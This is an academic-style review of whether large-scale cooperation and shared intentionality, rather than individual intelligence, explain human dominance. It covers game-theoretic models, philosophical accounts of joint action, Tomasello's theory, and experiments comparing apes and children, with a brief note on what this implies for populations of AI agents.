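# Shared intentionality and large-scale cooperation as the source of human dominance, and what this implies for populations of AI systems

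## The claim that cooperation, and not individual problem-solving, made humans dominant

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Both species live in groups, use tools and learn from one another. But chimpanzees survive in shrinking patches of African forest, while more than eight billion humans have spread over nearly every land habitat on Earth and now determine, mostly unintentionally, how much forest the chimpanzees keep. Some psychologists, anthropologists and historians argue that humans came to dominate the planet because they work together in larger numbers, and on more kinds of task, than any other mammal. They favor this over the familiar explanation that humans are cleverer, and argue that a human cut off from other people is not an especially formidable animal.

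Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, call humans "ultrasocial" because they cooperate on a far larger scale and far more intensely than other mammals. The scale varies among human societies, from hamlets and extended families to states in which millions of people routinely cooperate, and the growth from small communities to vast states took only about 12,000 years. Researchers have not settled whether cooperation explains human dominance. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, describe their subject as poorly understood.

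There are five competing explanations for human dominance. The oldest credits individual reasoning. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, defend a modern version in which genetic change enlarged the brain's general capacity to process information and share it among memory, attention and learning. They oppose what Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* calls "silver bullet" theories, in which one special trait, such as social reasoning or tool use, made human intelligence unique.

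The psychologist Michael Tomasello explains human cooperation by shared intentionality, the capacity to pursue goals and attend to things together, with each participant knowing that the others are doing so too. His proposal, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that this capacity arose when human ancestors came to depend on one another for survival. Other researchers explain cooperation by temperament. According to the "self-domestication" hypothesis, humans became tamer, somewhat as dogs did, and could work together because they tolerated one another.

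A fourth explanation is based on social norms and institutions. Social norms are shared rules of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and will enforce. Institutions are organized sets of roles and norms that serve a purpose, such as courts or markets. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2021), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, argue that as groups grew, people changed the rules of their interactions so that helping the group still benefited the helper. The last explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2024) attributes human brilliance to shared information rather than innate brainpower. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes how many people of fairly modest intelligence, by inventing and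 selecting over generations, produce things no lone genius could have designed.

Writers often group the last four together as "the cooperative account", which is a little misleading. People can copy a neighbor's fishhook without cooperating with the neighbor, so culture could in principle accumulate among fairly selfish individuals. The social explanations also depend on individual cognitive ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* presents a model in which animals with too little capacity of their own give off no cues worth copying, and social learning never takes hold among them. The dispute is over how much each factor contributed, and in what order.

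### Harari's version and what it assumes

Most people who know the cooperative account learned it from Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*. *Why humans run the world* (Harari, 2015) sorts social animals by how many cooperate and how flexibly. Ants and bees cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, so a hive cannot reorganize itself to meet a new threat. (*Sapiens*, as quoted by Farnam Street, adds that they cooperate only with close relatives.) Wolves and chimpanzees cooperate much more flexibly, but only with partners they know personally, which keeps their groups small. Only humans cooperate flexibly with countless strangers. Harari writes that if one human and one chimpanzee were put on a lone island, the chimpanzee would be more likely to survive, but that a thousand humans would easily beat a thousand chimpanzees.

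Harari argues that shared stories make large-scale cooperation possible. Two strangers can trade bananas for a piece of green paper because both believe that the paper has value, and he puts gods, nations, human rights and legal systems in the same class of useful fictions. This cooperation can also be harmful, and he counts prisons and concentration camps as examples of it.

Harari's island argument is vivid, but it assumes a lot. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe European explorers stranded in Australia, Panama or the Arctic who could not work out how to detoxify plants, make suitable clothing or find water. These cases are close to a real test, and they support Harari's low opinion of the unaided human. But explorers usually traveled in organized parties, with a common language and a chain of command, and lacked local knowledge. Their failures are therefore better evidence for cumulative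 culture than for flexible cooperation with strangers. They also barely affect Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument, since survival on an island depends on strength and knowledge of the local food as well as on reasoning.

Harari's contest between a thousand humans and a thousand chimpanzees has a different weakness, which is that it does not isolate cooperation. The humans also have language, foresight and a lifetime of learned skills. Isolating cooperation would require a thousand humans who had these other advantages but could not cooperate, and no such group exists. The contest therefore illustrates the claim but gives no independent reason to believe it.

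Harari also assumes that believing the same fictions is enough to make people obey the same laws. Tax evaders are a counterexample. They believe in the state and its currency, and their belief in the currency gives them a reason to evade tax.

Powers and colleagues define human flexibility more precisely, as people's ability to change the rules of their own interactions within a lifetime, by argument, bargaining or trial and error. No clear case of this has been found in another animal. When the Ache, a foraging people, took up horticulture, they debated in local meetings and voted to move fields from public to private ownership. Bees cannot change their rules this way, and this difference from humans does not depend on anyone believing in a fiction.

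### Two problems that any cooperating group must solve

Harari's essay does not distinguish coordination problems from free-rider problems. In a coordination problem, everyone gains if they match their actions, but they may fail to do so. In a free-rider problem, each person gains by enjoying a common benefit while leaving others to provide it, as the tax evader does.

The example for coordination is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives the hare a value of 3, a share of the stag a value of 4, and hunting stag alone a value of 0. If both hunt stag, neither has a reason to switch. The same is true if both hunt hare, although both are then worse off. Let *p* be the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag. Hunting stag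 is then worth 4*p* on average, which beats the certain 3 only if *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and sensibly takes the hare. Neither hunter is tempted to cheat, but each may choose the hare for lack of assurance that the other will hunt stag.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups. David Hume observed that two neighbors can easily agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but that a thousand cannot. Suppose the stag escapes unless every hunter holds to the plan, and each decides independently. With Skyrms's payoffs, for hunting stag to be worthwhile, a hunter in a party of ten must be about 97 percent sure that each of the others will hold to the plan, and a hunter in a party of a thousand must be 99.97 percent sure.

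A population also does not switch easily from hunting hare to hunting stag. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare hunters do best, so people who imitate success keep hunting hare. Skyrms reports that even with rare random mistakes, the population still spends almost all its time hunting hare. The outcome improves when hunters can learn whom to hunt with. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, stag hunters in a small group find one another and prosper, and the rest gradually copy them, provided that people change partners faster than they change strategies.

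For free riding the standard example is the public goods game. Four players receive 20 coins each, and each decides in private how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whoever gave. Each coin given therefore returns 0.4 coins to the giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. A player who gives *g* coins goes home with

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the total that all four gave).

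If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 32 coins. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* calculates for the same game that if one player keeps all 20 while the others give all of theirs, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody gives, each of the four players ends with 20, which is 12 fewer than if everyone had given everything. Yet whatever the others do, a player earns more by keeping each coin. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports an experiment with ten rounds of this game, played for real money. When players could not punish one another, between 53 and 75 percent of them gave nothing in the last round, and the rest gave little.

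A hunter who is certain that the others will join the stag hunt will join too, but a self-interested player who is certain that the other three will fill the pot still does best by giving nothing. A promise, a signal or a shared story, such as Harari's example of money, can therefore solve a coordination problem. Preventing free riding requires either a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, or people who care about more than their payoffs.

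Skyrms connects the two problems by starting with the prisoner's dilemma, which is the free-rider problem for two people. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the partner gets 1. Now suppose each round has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another, so the game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Suppose also that some players are retaliators, who cooperate until their partner defects and then never cooperate again. Two retaliators earn an average of 7.5 each over the whole game. A constant defector who meets a retaliator earns only 7, and the retaliator gets 4. Two constant defectors earn 5 each. Repetition has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, because a player now does better by cooperating with a retaliator than by cheating one, but still needs to trust that the partner will cooperate.

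It works only for people who expect to meet again, though, and large societies depend on dealings among people who may not. Each person's return on giving also shrinks as the group grows. In a public goods game with a thousand players and the same multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back 0.0016 coins for each coin given. Powers and colleagues point out that in a hunting party of five, anyone who slacks soon notices a smaller chance of meat, whereas one person's contribution to a road or an irrigation system makes no noticeable difference to that person, and the benefit may be years away. They conclude that small and large societies face the same kinds of dilemma, but that size makes the dilemmas much harder. An explanation of human dominance that relies on cooperation with countless strangers has to show why people cooperate when they may not meet again and when they get back almost nothing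 from their own contribution.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about human dominance tend to mix up three questions: what differs between humans and other apes, what started the growth of human abilities, and what sustains human power now. Harari's essay concludes directly from the premise that only humans cooperate flexibly in large numbers that this is why they rule. This treats an answer to the first question as an answer to the third.

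Researchers who compare humans with other apes still dispute how they differ. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some credit chimpanzees and orangutans with joint attention, joint commitments and even norms. If they are right, researchers have to explain why apes with these capacities never built anything like human culture.

Accounts of what started the growth differ on the order of events. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that neither language nor superior intelligence could have started human cooperation, because both make it easier to lie, cheat and steal. They think greater sociality came earlier and made language possible. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) describes the mental capacities for culture as an adaptation to the way early foragers lived, in egalitarian camps with unrelated people, dividing their labor and moving often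 between camps. The prey-size decline hypothesis, one of several listed in *Through Time and Across Traits*, holds that as the animals people hunted became smaller, hunters came under pressure to improve their tools, intelligence and cooperation. In either of the last two accounts, the capacity to share goals could be the largest difference between humans and apes and still be a result of the process that set humans apart.

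Powers and colleagues point out that large societies arose only a few thousand years ago, probably too recently for evolution to have changed much in how people make decisions. Whatever sets humans apart biologically existed for a very long time without producing a state. Rules did change, however. The Kapauku Papuans, a small-scale society, have about 120 of them, while in the United States 40,000 new laws took effect in 2014 alone. Individual intelligence may also help sustain human power today, even if it did not create it, and Henrich and Muthukrishna grant that language and cognitive ability support cooperation.

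Whether individual reasoning or cooperation made humans dominant matters for forecasts about AI. If better individual reasoning did, one machine that reasons better than any person might displace humans, but if cooperation did, forecasters need to know how well many AI systems can work together and with people. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) fully accept the cooperative explanation in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* and expect the next leap to come from mixed societies of humans and machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats coordination among many AI agents as one plausible path to superintelligence but leaves open how much a group of near-identical models would gain from it.

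The evidence comes from several fields, few of which bear on all three questions. Experiments that give apes and young children the same tasks, and comparisons of temperament across species, address how humans differ from other animals. Economic games and fieldwork test how strangers keep cooperating, and models of cultural learning test how knowledge builds up in a population. The record since the last ice age is useful because human power grew enormously over that period while brains stayed much the same. Psychologists have also measured how much groups outperform their own members. Researchers now run similar experiments on populations and teams of AI agents, which are language models that have tools and a goal and act over many steps.

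## What it means to share a goal or attention

To test whether chimpanzees share goals, psychologists first have to decide what counts as sharing one. Philosophers have argued about this since around 1990, often by comparing two scenes that look the same from the outside. Suppose two friends agree to paint a house and take a side each. Down the street, a husband and wife each hire a painter without telling the other, and the two painters, who have never met, happen to start on opposite sides of the house. Both houses get painted, perhaps with identical brushstrokes, but only the friends painted a house together.

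A common goal does not distinguish the friends from the strangers, who were also both trying to get a house painted. *Planning for Collective Agency* gives the example of two strangers who each independently intend to paint the same large bridge red. Their actions all aim at a single outcome, but the strangers are not acting together.

### Three accounts of the two painters

The philosopher Searle argues in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (2010) that people who act together have a kind of intention that others lack. When friends paint a house together, each intends "we are painting the house" and paints one side as part of that. Strangers painting the same house each intend only "I am painting the house." Searle holds that these we-intentions are primitive, meaning that no combination of individual intentions adds up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts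 his argument, which uses a graduating class of business students who all believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each plans to pursue selfish interests, intends to help humanity by doing so, and expects the others to do the same. Their intentions and beliefs match, but they are not cooperating.

But a we-intention exists in one person's head, and Searle accepts that someone could have one while hallucinating a partner. If one of the hired painters mistook the other for a teammate, he would have a we-intention, but the two would not be painting together. Two people can also have we-intentions that don't match, as when one wants "us" to go to the beach this afternoon and the other wants "us" to work in the library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle does not explain how different people's intentions have to fit together. Calling the capacity for we-intentions primitive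 also makes its evolution hard to explain, since it leaves no simpler parts from which the capacity could have developed.

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of the ordinary plans that people make for themselves. His five conditions, applied to the friends, are these:

1. Each intends that the two of them paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention, which rules out forcing or tricking the other into it.
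3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other as they work.
4. Each will keep the intention if the other does and drop it if the other drops it, other things being equal.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

The strangers fail most of these. If one packed up at noon, the other would carry on and paint the whole house. Friends also don't share an intention to paint the house if one means to paint it green all over, the other means to paint it purple, and neither will adjust. They can share the intention for different reasons, though. One may want a better selling price while the other enjoys being on a ladder.

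The philosopher David Velleman raised a difficulty for accounts like this one. People can only intend what they think is up to them, and whether two people paint a house together is not up to either one alone. Bratman answers with his fourth condition. If each friend's intention will last as long as the other's, each can be fairly confident that sticking to the plan will lead to them painting the house together.

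*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) centers on what the friends owe each other. On Gilbert's account, people act together when they act on a joint commitment to pursue some goal "as a body." They make that commitment by openly showing one another that they are ready for it. In her example, Marta and José are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta has the standing to demand an explanation and to rebuke him, which a bystander does not obviously have, and José should have gotten her agreement before quitting. The same goes for a friend who puts down the brush at noon, whereas a hired painter who left would owe the other painter nothing. Gilbert even allows that two people can act together when neither personally wants the result, a case Bratman's conditions do not cover. Marta may plan to start a quarrel and José to complain of a sore knee, each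 hoping to turn back halfway.

Bratman replies that obligations often accompany shared activity without being part of it. Members of a string quartet who all read Ayn Rand and insist that they owe one another nothing could still play together. He also asks what obligations could hold among people who engage in torture together. Gilbert answers that the standing to make a demand is not a moral matter, so wrongdoers have it even though they should not use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further objections to her account. Many philosophers think her claim that nobody may withdraw alone is too strict, and the exchange in which people express their readiness already seems to be a joint activity, which would make the account circular.

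Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts can both help explain human cooperation, and Tomasello's theory borrows from each. In a coordination problem such as a stag hunt, a hunter lacks assurance that the partner will stick to the plan, which Bratman's conditions supply. Gilbert's joint commitment gives a partner who is tempted to quit or cheat a reason not to. A species that lived by hunting in pairs would have had a use for both the assurance and the commitment.

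### Tomasello's conditions for joint agency

In his entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Tomasello describes what two individuals need to form a "joint agency." They first need a joint goal. If two friends are painting a house, for example, each must have the goal that they paint it together. This must also be part of their common ground, so that each knows the other has the goal and knows that the other knows. Each then has a role to coordinate with the partner's, such as scraping off old paint ahead of the brush. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) suggest that human partners understand both roles as if from above, and so can swap them.

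Working toward a joint goal also requires joint attention. Suppose a board under a window is rotten. The two strangers might both notice it, but each would notice it alone. The friends attend to it jointly if both are looking at it and both know that they both are. Each still has a separate perspective, since the one on the ladder may see rot higher up that the one on the ground can't. Ideally, each tells the other whatever would help with the other's role. Because either may be tempted to stop, they may begin with a joint commitment, which can be as simple as one proposing the job and the other saying "Sure." After that, each is entitled to rebuke the other for slacking or taking an unfair share of the reward.

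Communication and explicit commitment improve joint agency, but its core is a joint goal that both partners know they have. Tomasello and colleagues call this knowledge recursive mind reading, because each partner has to think about what the other thinks the first is thinking. They treat it as the basic ability behind joint goals, joint attention and everything that people regard as public knowledge.

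### From foraging partners to cultural groups

Tomasello and colleagues explain the origin of these abilities with the interdependence hypothesis, which starts from collaboration that benefits both partners. Most other theories of human cooperation start from altruism, and ask why anyone would make a sacrifice to help someone else. Around two million years ago the climate became cooler and drier, open country spread, and ground-living monkeys probably competed with early humans for plant food. Early humans may have turned to scavenging large carcasses, which took several individuals because other carnivores wanted the meat too. Those who tolerated others at a carcass did better, and individuals who tried to keep all the meat were avoided. Scavenging later gave way to active hunting and gathering with partners. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and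 Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) think that this way of life was firmly in place by about 400,000 years ago, when people who could not work with a partner went hungry.

Dependence on a partner changes the payoffs. Tomasello and colleagues imagine two thieves, one who can only pick locks and one who can only crack safes, and who have no other way to get food. When the police question them separately, there is no prisoner's dilemma, because going free alone would mean starving. Dependence also makes it worthwhile to help a partner in trouble whenever

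*s* × *B* > *C*,

where *B* is the benefit of the help, *C* is its cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and *s* is the helper's stake in having that partner alive and fit to work. If a partner's survival would improve the helper's foraging enough to bring 1.3 more offspring, a sacrifice of 1.2 pays. The rule has the same form as the one biologists use for helping relatives, with the stake in place of the degree of kinship. The partner does not have to return the favor. It is enough that the partner hunts with the helper again, which the partner wants to do anyway. One free-rider problem remains, as the paper admits, since everyone would prefer that somebody else did the helping.

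Free riding is hardly possible in a hunting pair, because if either partner slacks, neither eats. It became easier as groups grew and began to compete with one another. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera date this change to about 150,000 years ago, when modern humans began to form cultural groups. People now had to work with strangers from their own group, and Tomasello and colleagues argue that they did so by extending the habits of small partnerships to the whole group. If everyone nets fish in the same way, two strangers can fish together immediately. Partners' judgments of each other became social norms. For example, whoever smokes out the bees has to do it in the known way, or no one gets honey. Institutions then created positions, such as chief, that exist only because everyone accepts them. Tomasello calls the earlier form of shared intentionality, between partners, joint intentionality,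 and the later, group-wide form collective intentionality.

Collective intentionality is supposed to lead to cumulative culture through teaching. Adults show children how a thing should be done, children conform, and so techniques last long enough for later generations to build on them. This explains why a good spear design survives better than it explains where improvements come from, since a population of perfect conformists would never improve a spear. Tomasello and colleagues also consider cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them outcompete other groups. They think it explains why particular norms won out, but not how people became able to create norms.

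The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, in a comment printed with the 2012 paper, doubts that early foragers faced a stag hunt. A chimpanzee that leaves a fig tree to chase a monkey risks little, because the figs will still be there. She adds that human infants seek joint activity long before they are old enough to forage. She prefers the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's explanation, in which human mothers relied on helpers to raise their children, and infants who were good at engaging adults got more care. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera concede that the interdependence hypothesis cannot readily explain why these skills appear so early, but they argue that an infant's need for attention cannot explain norms and institutions. They therefore combine the two accounts, proposing that some skills evolved in infants and spread to adults, while others evolved in adults and came to appear earlier in childhood.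 The combination is plausible but hard to refute, because almost any order in which the skills appear would fit it.

Since 2022 Tomasello has restated the theory in terms of agency. *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) describes some organisms as feedback control systems, which pursue a goal, decide how to reach it and monitor whether their actions are working. *The Evolution of Agency* lists four types of agent in the order they appeared: early vertebrates were goal-directed, early mammals were intentional, early apes were rational, and early humans were the first to share agency with one another. *Agency and Cognitive Development* describes a similar sequence in children, who become joint agents at 9 to 12 months and collective agents at three to four years. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) proposes that AI researchers could learn from this sequence. The restatement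 makes the transition from ape to human look more gradual, since shared agency becomes another layer of control on top of older ones. But Tomasello still holds that only humans form joint and collective agencies.

### Whether joint action needs recursive mind reading

Bratman offers his five conditions as sufficient for acting together, not as necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could also make it possible. So an ape that doesn't meet them might still be acting jointly. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, cite a thought experiment by Stephen Butterfill and Elisabeth Pacherie about a creature that has no idea that others have minds. It can track what others are trying to do, and it notices the same things they do, so it can usually act as though they all knew the same things. Butterfill and Pacherie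 argue that such creatures could perform some forms of joint action.

Making mind reading a requirement also creates a problem for the evolutionary story. If early humans evolved recursive mind reading because they foraged together, then they must have foraged together before they had it. Tomasello and colleagues have an answer. Chimpanzees that hunt in groups seem either to follow a leader or simply to expect that the others will come along, and early humans could have started the same way. They would have needed to know each other's minds only when they had too much to lose by giving up the hare in the mere hope that others would join them. This is coherent, but it means that recursive mind reading cannot be what first made humans collaborate.

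### Whether joint agency is a single human trait

Downes and colleagues go further and deny that humans have a single capacity for joint agency that other animals lack. A hunter has to recognize companions, keep track of where they are, anticipate what they will do, follow their gaze and remember the plan. Each of these abilities has its own evolutionary history, and other species have many of them.

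Their evidence comes from group hunting. A wolf pack's chance of killing an elk rises with pack size up to four wolves and then tends to fall, apparently because some wolves hang back. Bison are more dangerous, and the chance of killing one rises up to eleven wolves. Groups of four or fewer are about half as likely to start chasing bison as elk. Off Hawaii, 16 to 28 spinner dolphins form a circle around a shoal of fish and tighten it. Pairs from opposite sides then take turns darting in to feed. Off Florida, one bottlenose dolphin whistles and then drives fish toward a waiting line of others.

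The dolphins are better evidence than the wolves. A wolf hunting only for itself would also leave an elk to four companions who could manage without it, and avoid bison when it had little support. The dolphins' orderly turn-taking is harder to explain by self-interest alone. Even so, Downes and colleagues describe no animal that objects when a partner quits, so their cases come closer to Bratman's account of acting together than to Gilbert's.

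Their theoretical argument is a dilemma. If joint agency only means that individuals adjust to one another in ways that benefit them, it is everywhere, since even bacteria solve public goods problems. If it means a rich understanding of other minds, it is rare and probably evolved late, so it cannot explain the evolution of the abilities that make it up. Tomasello can accept much of this, because in his account the need to forage together drove the change. The dilemma is a stronger objection to popular versions of the theory, in which a single new capacity appeared and made everything else possible.

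Tomasello replies in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science by asking why such capable apes have no human-like culture. This is a fair challenge to anyone who credits apes with the whole set of abilities, including norms and institutions, but it does not show that apes lack joint goals. By Tomasello's own dates, early humans had joint intentionality for about 250,000 years before they formed cultural groups, and he thinks larger populations and competition between groups caused the change. Apes could likewise have joint intentionality without ever having met those conditions.

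### What the theory leaves to experiments

Careful definitions help researchers decide what to look for and expose bad inferences, but they cannot show which animals actually share goals. Fossils cannot show this either. Remains at ancient home bases show that people carried large prey back, but not what the hunters knew about one another's intentions, and Tomasello and colleagues call their account speculative. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that natural selection does not favor traits for their future benefits, so the benefits humans now get from cooperating cannot explain why they evolved a taste for it and chimpanzees did not.

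Watching animals cooperate often doesn't show what they share. When chimpanzees in the Taï Forest hunt monkeys, one gives chase, others block the escape routes and another waits in ambush. Some field researchers describe this as a shared goal with assigned roles. Tomasello and colleagues think that each chimpanzee may simply be going wherever it has the best chance of catching the monkey, given where the others are. The animals would make much the same movements either way, just as the friends and the strangers might make the same brushstrokes. But if one painter stopped halfway, the remaining stranger would keep painting, while the remaining friend would go and find out what was wrong. For this reason, psychologists have had apes and young children work with a partner who suddenly stops.

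## Experiments that compare apes and children at working together

*Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) reports the best-known experiment in which a partner suddenly stops. An adult played four cooperative games with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young chimpanzees. In some games, the partners had to work an apparatus from both sides to get a toy out. Other games had no prize, such as one in which the partners bounced a block on a small trampoline they held between them. At a set point in each game, the adult stopped playing. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again, but the chimpanzees never did, instead ignoring the adult and trying to reach the goal alone.

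If the children were trying to restore a shared goal and the chimpanzees had none, this is the difference Tomasello's theory predicts. But the comparison included only three chimpanzees, all juveniles between 33 and 51 months old.

Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025), in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, tested older apes with a simpler game. A person and an ape played tug-of-war with a garden hose, usually through the mesh of the cage. The ape was much stronger, so the game lasted only if it held back. After a few pulls, the person let go and stood still for 15 to 30 seconds. The first time this happened, nine of thirteen adult bonobos and three of five adult chimpanzees tried to restart the game, for instance by handing back the hose or jerking it through the mesh. Over all trials, the adult bonobos did so in 29 of 52 and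 the chimpanzees in 43 of 58. None of the five infant bonobos tried on the first trial. When they tried in later trials, they mostly just touched the experimenter, who was usually their human foster mother.

The infants were about as old as the chimpanzees in the 2006 study, so the earlier result may reflect the apes' age. However, the children were even younger, and all of them tried to restart the game. Heesen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often apes gesture at a motionless person without a game beforehand. They also counted dropping the hose outside the cage as an attempt to restart, but an ape that had lost interest might also do that.

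### Wanting a game and owing a partner

Someone who tries to bring a partner back into a game may just enjoy the game, whether or not the players owe one another anything. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2011), in *Collaborative Partner or Social Tool?*, concede that trying to re-engage a partner had been a relatively weak criterion for a joint goal. They gave children a game they could play just as well alone, and the children still tried to bring the partner back. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, notes that nobody had run this version with apes.

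Other researchers have looked for signs of joint commitment between apes. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2020), in *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, interrupted bonobos by calling one animal's name or making noises that suggested food was coming. The bonobos were more likely to resume what they had been doing if they had been grooming a partner than if they had been grooming or playing alone. Tomasello replies that this may only show that bonobos prefer company. To detect commitment, he wants researchers to compare two social activities, only one of which the partners have agreed to. Partners who feel committed should protest when the other quits, and excuse themselves before quitting.

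This is a reasonable standard, but young children do not meet it either. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, point out that in one such experiment two-year-olds reacted the same way whether or not they had agreed to play together, while three-year-olds reacted differently. So the children in the 2006 experiment, none of them older than two, showed at most that they wanted a partner back. Sauciuc and Persson also object that protest and apology depend heavily on language, so they are poor tests for apes.

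A better test rewards one partner early, so that it gains nothing by staying. Greenberg and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees work together and unexpectedly gave one its reward halfway through. Tomasello reports that this chimpanzee nearly always took the food and left. When Hamann and colleagues did the same with children, the child rewarded early put off enjoying the reward and kept working until the other had one too. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the interrupted games are, although Sauciuc and Persson note that children of two and a half did not stay to help.

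### Agreeing on a plan before acting

Most tests of animal cooperation use an out-of-reach tray that two animals must pull in together. *Pet dogs prefer to work alone than to engage in a challenging cooperative task* (2026) describes a problem with this design that also applies to ape research. The animals get nothing unless they cooperate, and they can succeed by learning to pull whenever a partner is near. A stag hunt is more revealing because each animal must give up a safe reward to cooperate.

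Tomasello describes an experiment that Duguid and colleagues ran with pairs of chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee was eating raisins when bananas appeared a few meters away, and it took both of them to get the bananas. If a chimpanzee left its raisins, a spring-loaded door locked them away. In almost every trial, one chimpanzee simply set off for the bananas and the other followed. Only the leader took a risk, since the follower could see that its partner had already gone.

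The experimenters then put up a barrier, so that the chimpanzees had to raise themselves to see each other. They now succeeded much less often, and mainly when both happened to go at once. They never called or gestured over the barrier before leaving the raisins, although children in the same situation often did. According to *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, chimpanzees that had already reached the better food sometimes clapped, stamped or banged on the grid if the partner was slow. So they could summon a partner, but they did it only after taking a risk that calling first could have reduced.

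Duguid and colleagues also had pairs of chimpanzees choose among several boxes, and rewarded them only if both chose the same one. After enough trials, a pair might settle on a particular box. But when chimpanzees from different successful pairs were put together, they took just as long to agree as before. Children agreed faster with each new partner. They had apparently learned to match their partner, while each chimpanzee had learned to pick a certain box.

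Researchers interpret some of this evidence in opposite ways. In one experiment by Melis and Tomasello, a chimpanzee could see which of two boxes held the tools that both partners needed, but only its partner could open the boxes. Tomasello emphasizes that the first chimpanzee never pointed to the correct box or slapped it, and that its partner at first chose at random. Sauciuc and Persson, describing what appears to be the same experiment, emphasize that the pairs quickly worked out a way to solve the task. Both descriptions can be true, because over many trials one chimpanzee learned to stand by the correct box and the other learned to go there. This is a form of communication, though a child would have pointed on the first trial.

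Sauciuc and Persson add that wild chimpanzees often call to one another. They give a distinctive bark before hunts, and hunts with more barking tend to be quicker and to attract more hunters. A chimpanzee about to travel may give a "travel hoo," check whether its allies have reacted, and repeat the call if they have not. An excited bark could bring others along without the caller intending it, which is roughly how Tomasello explains hunting calls. The travel hoo is harder to explain that way, because the caller checks for a response. Still, "let's go" is a simpler message than an offer like "I will leave my raisins if you leave yours."

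### Watching together

People tend to feel closer after watching a film together. Wolf and Tomasello (2019), in *Visually attending to a video together facilitates great ape social closeness*, found to their surprise that the same is true of apes. Chimpanzees and bonobos approached a person sooner if they had watched a video together than if the person had been reading. Pairs of chimpanzees also spent more time near each other after watching the same screen than after watching separate ones.

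This shared response does not require the mutual knowledge that defines joint attention. Wolf and Tomasello (2020), in *Human children, but not great apes, become socially closer by sharing an experience*, tried to isolate the effect of that knowledge by varying when an adult looked at a child. The child, aged about two and a half, sat behind an adult stranger who was facing a screen. In one condition, the adult turned and met the child's eyes just as a one-minute silent video began. In the other, the adult watched without turning, and met the child's eyes only when they came back into the same room afterward. Both groups got the same amount of eye contact, but only the first got a look that meant "we are watching this." The experimenters then timed how long the child took to come over and take a toy from the adult, up to 90 seconds.

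The 64 children in the final sample took an average of 16.7 seconds after the knowing look and 33.1 seconds without it. In a similar procedure with a human stranger, 14 chimpanzees and 5 bonobos averaged 38.0 seconds with the look and 35.0 seconds without it. Wolf and Tomasello conclude that the children understood what the look meant and the apes did not.

The ape result is too imprecise to support that. The 95 percent interval for the look's effect on the apes ran from arriving about 20 seconds sooner to about 26 seconds later. The children arrived 16 seconds sooner, which falls inside that interval, so the apes could have responded as strongly as the children did without this experiment detecting it. The testing conditions also differed. The children were with an adult of their own species and had a parent in the room, while the apes were behind a barrier, drinking juice, with a member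 of another species. A stare can also be a threat among primates, as *Mother–Infant Face‐to‐Face Interactions Serve a Similar Function in Humans and Other Apes* (2025) notes. Wolf and Tomasello reply that apes in the 2019 study responded to human and ape partners alike. But that study did not involve a knowing look, which is the part most likely to mean something different coming from a human.

Another problem, raised by studies of infants at home, is that the usual signs of joint attention come from Western families. Sauciuc and Persson cite a comparison of human and chimpanzee infants, in three settings for each species, that measured how often an infant engaged with a partner about an object. The two species' ranges overlapped, and *Early communicative gestures in human and chimpanzee 1-year-olds observed across diverse socioecological settings* puts the figure at about 65 percent of the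 time for both. It also reports that the chimpanzee infants held another's gaze more often than the human infants did.

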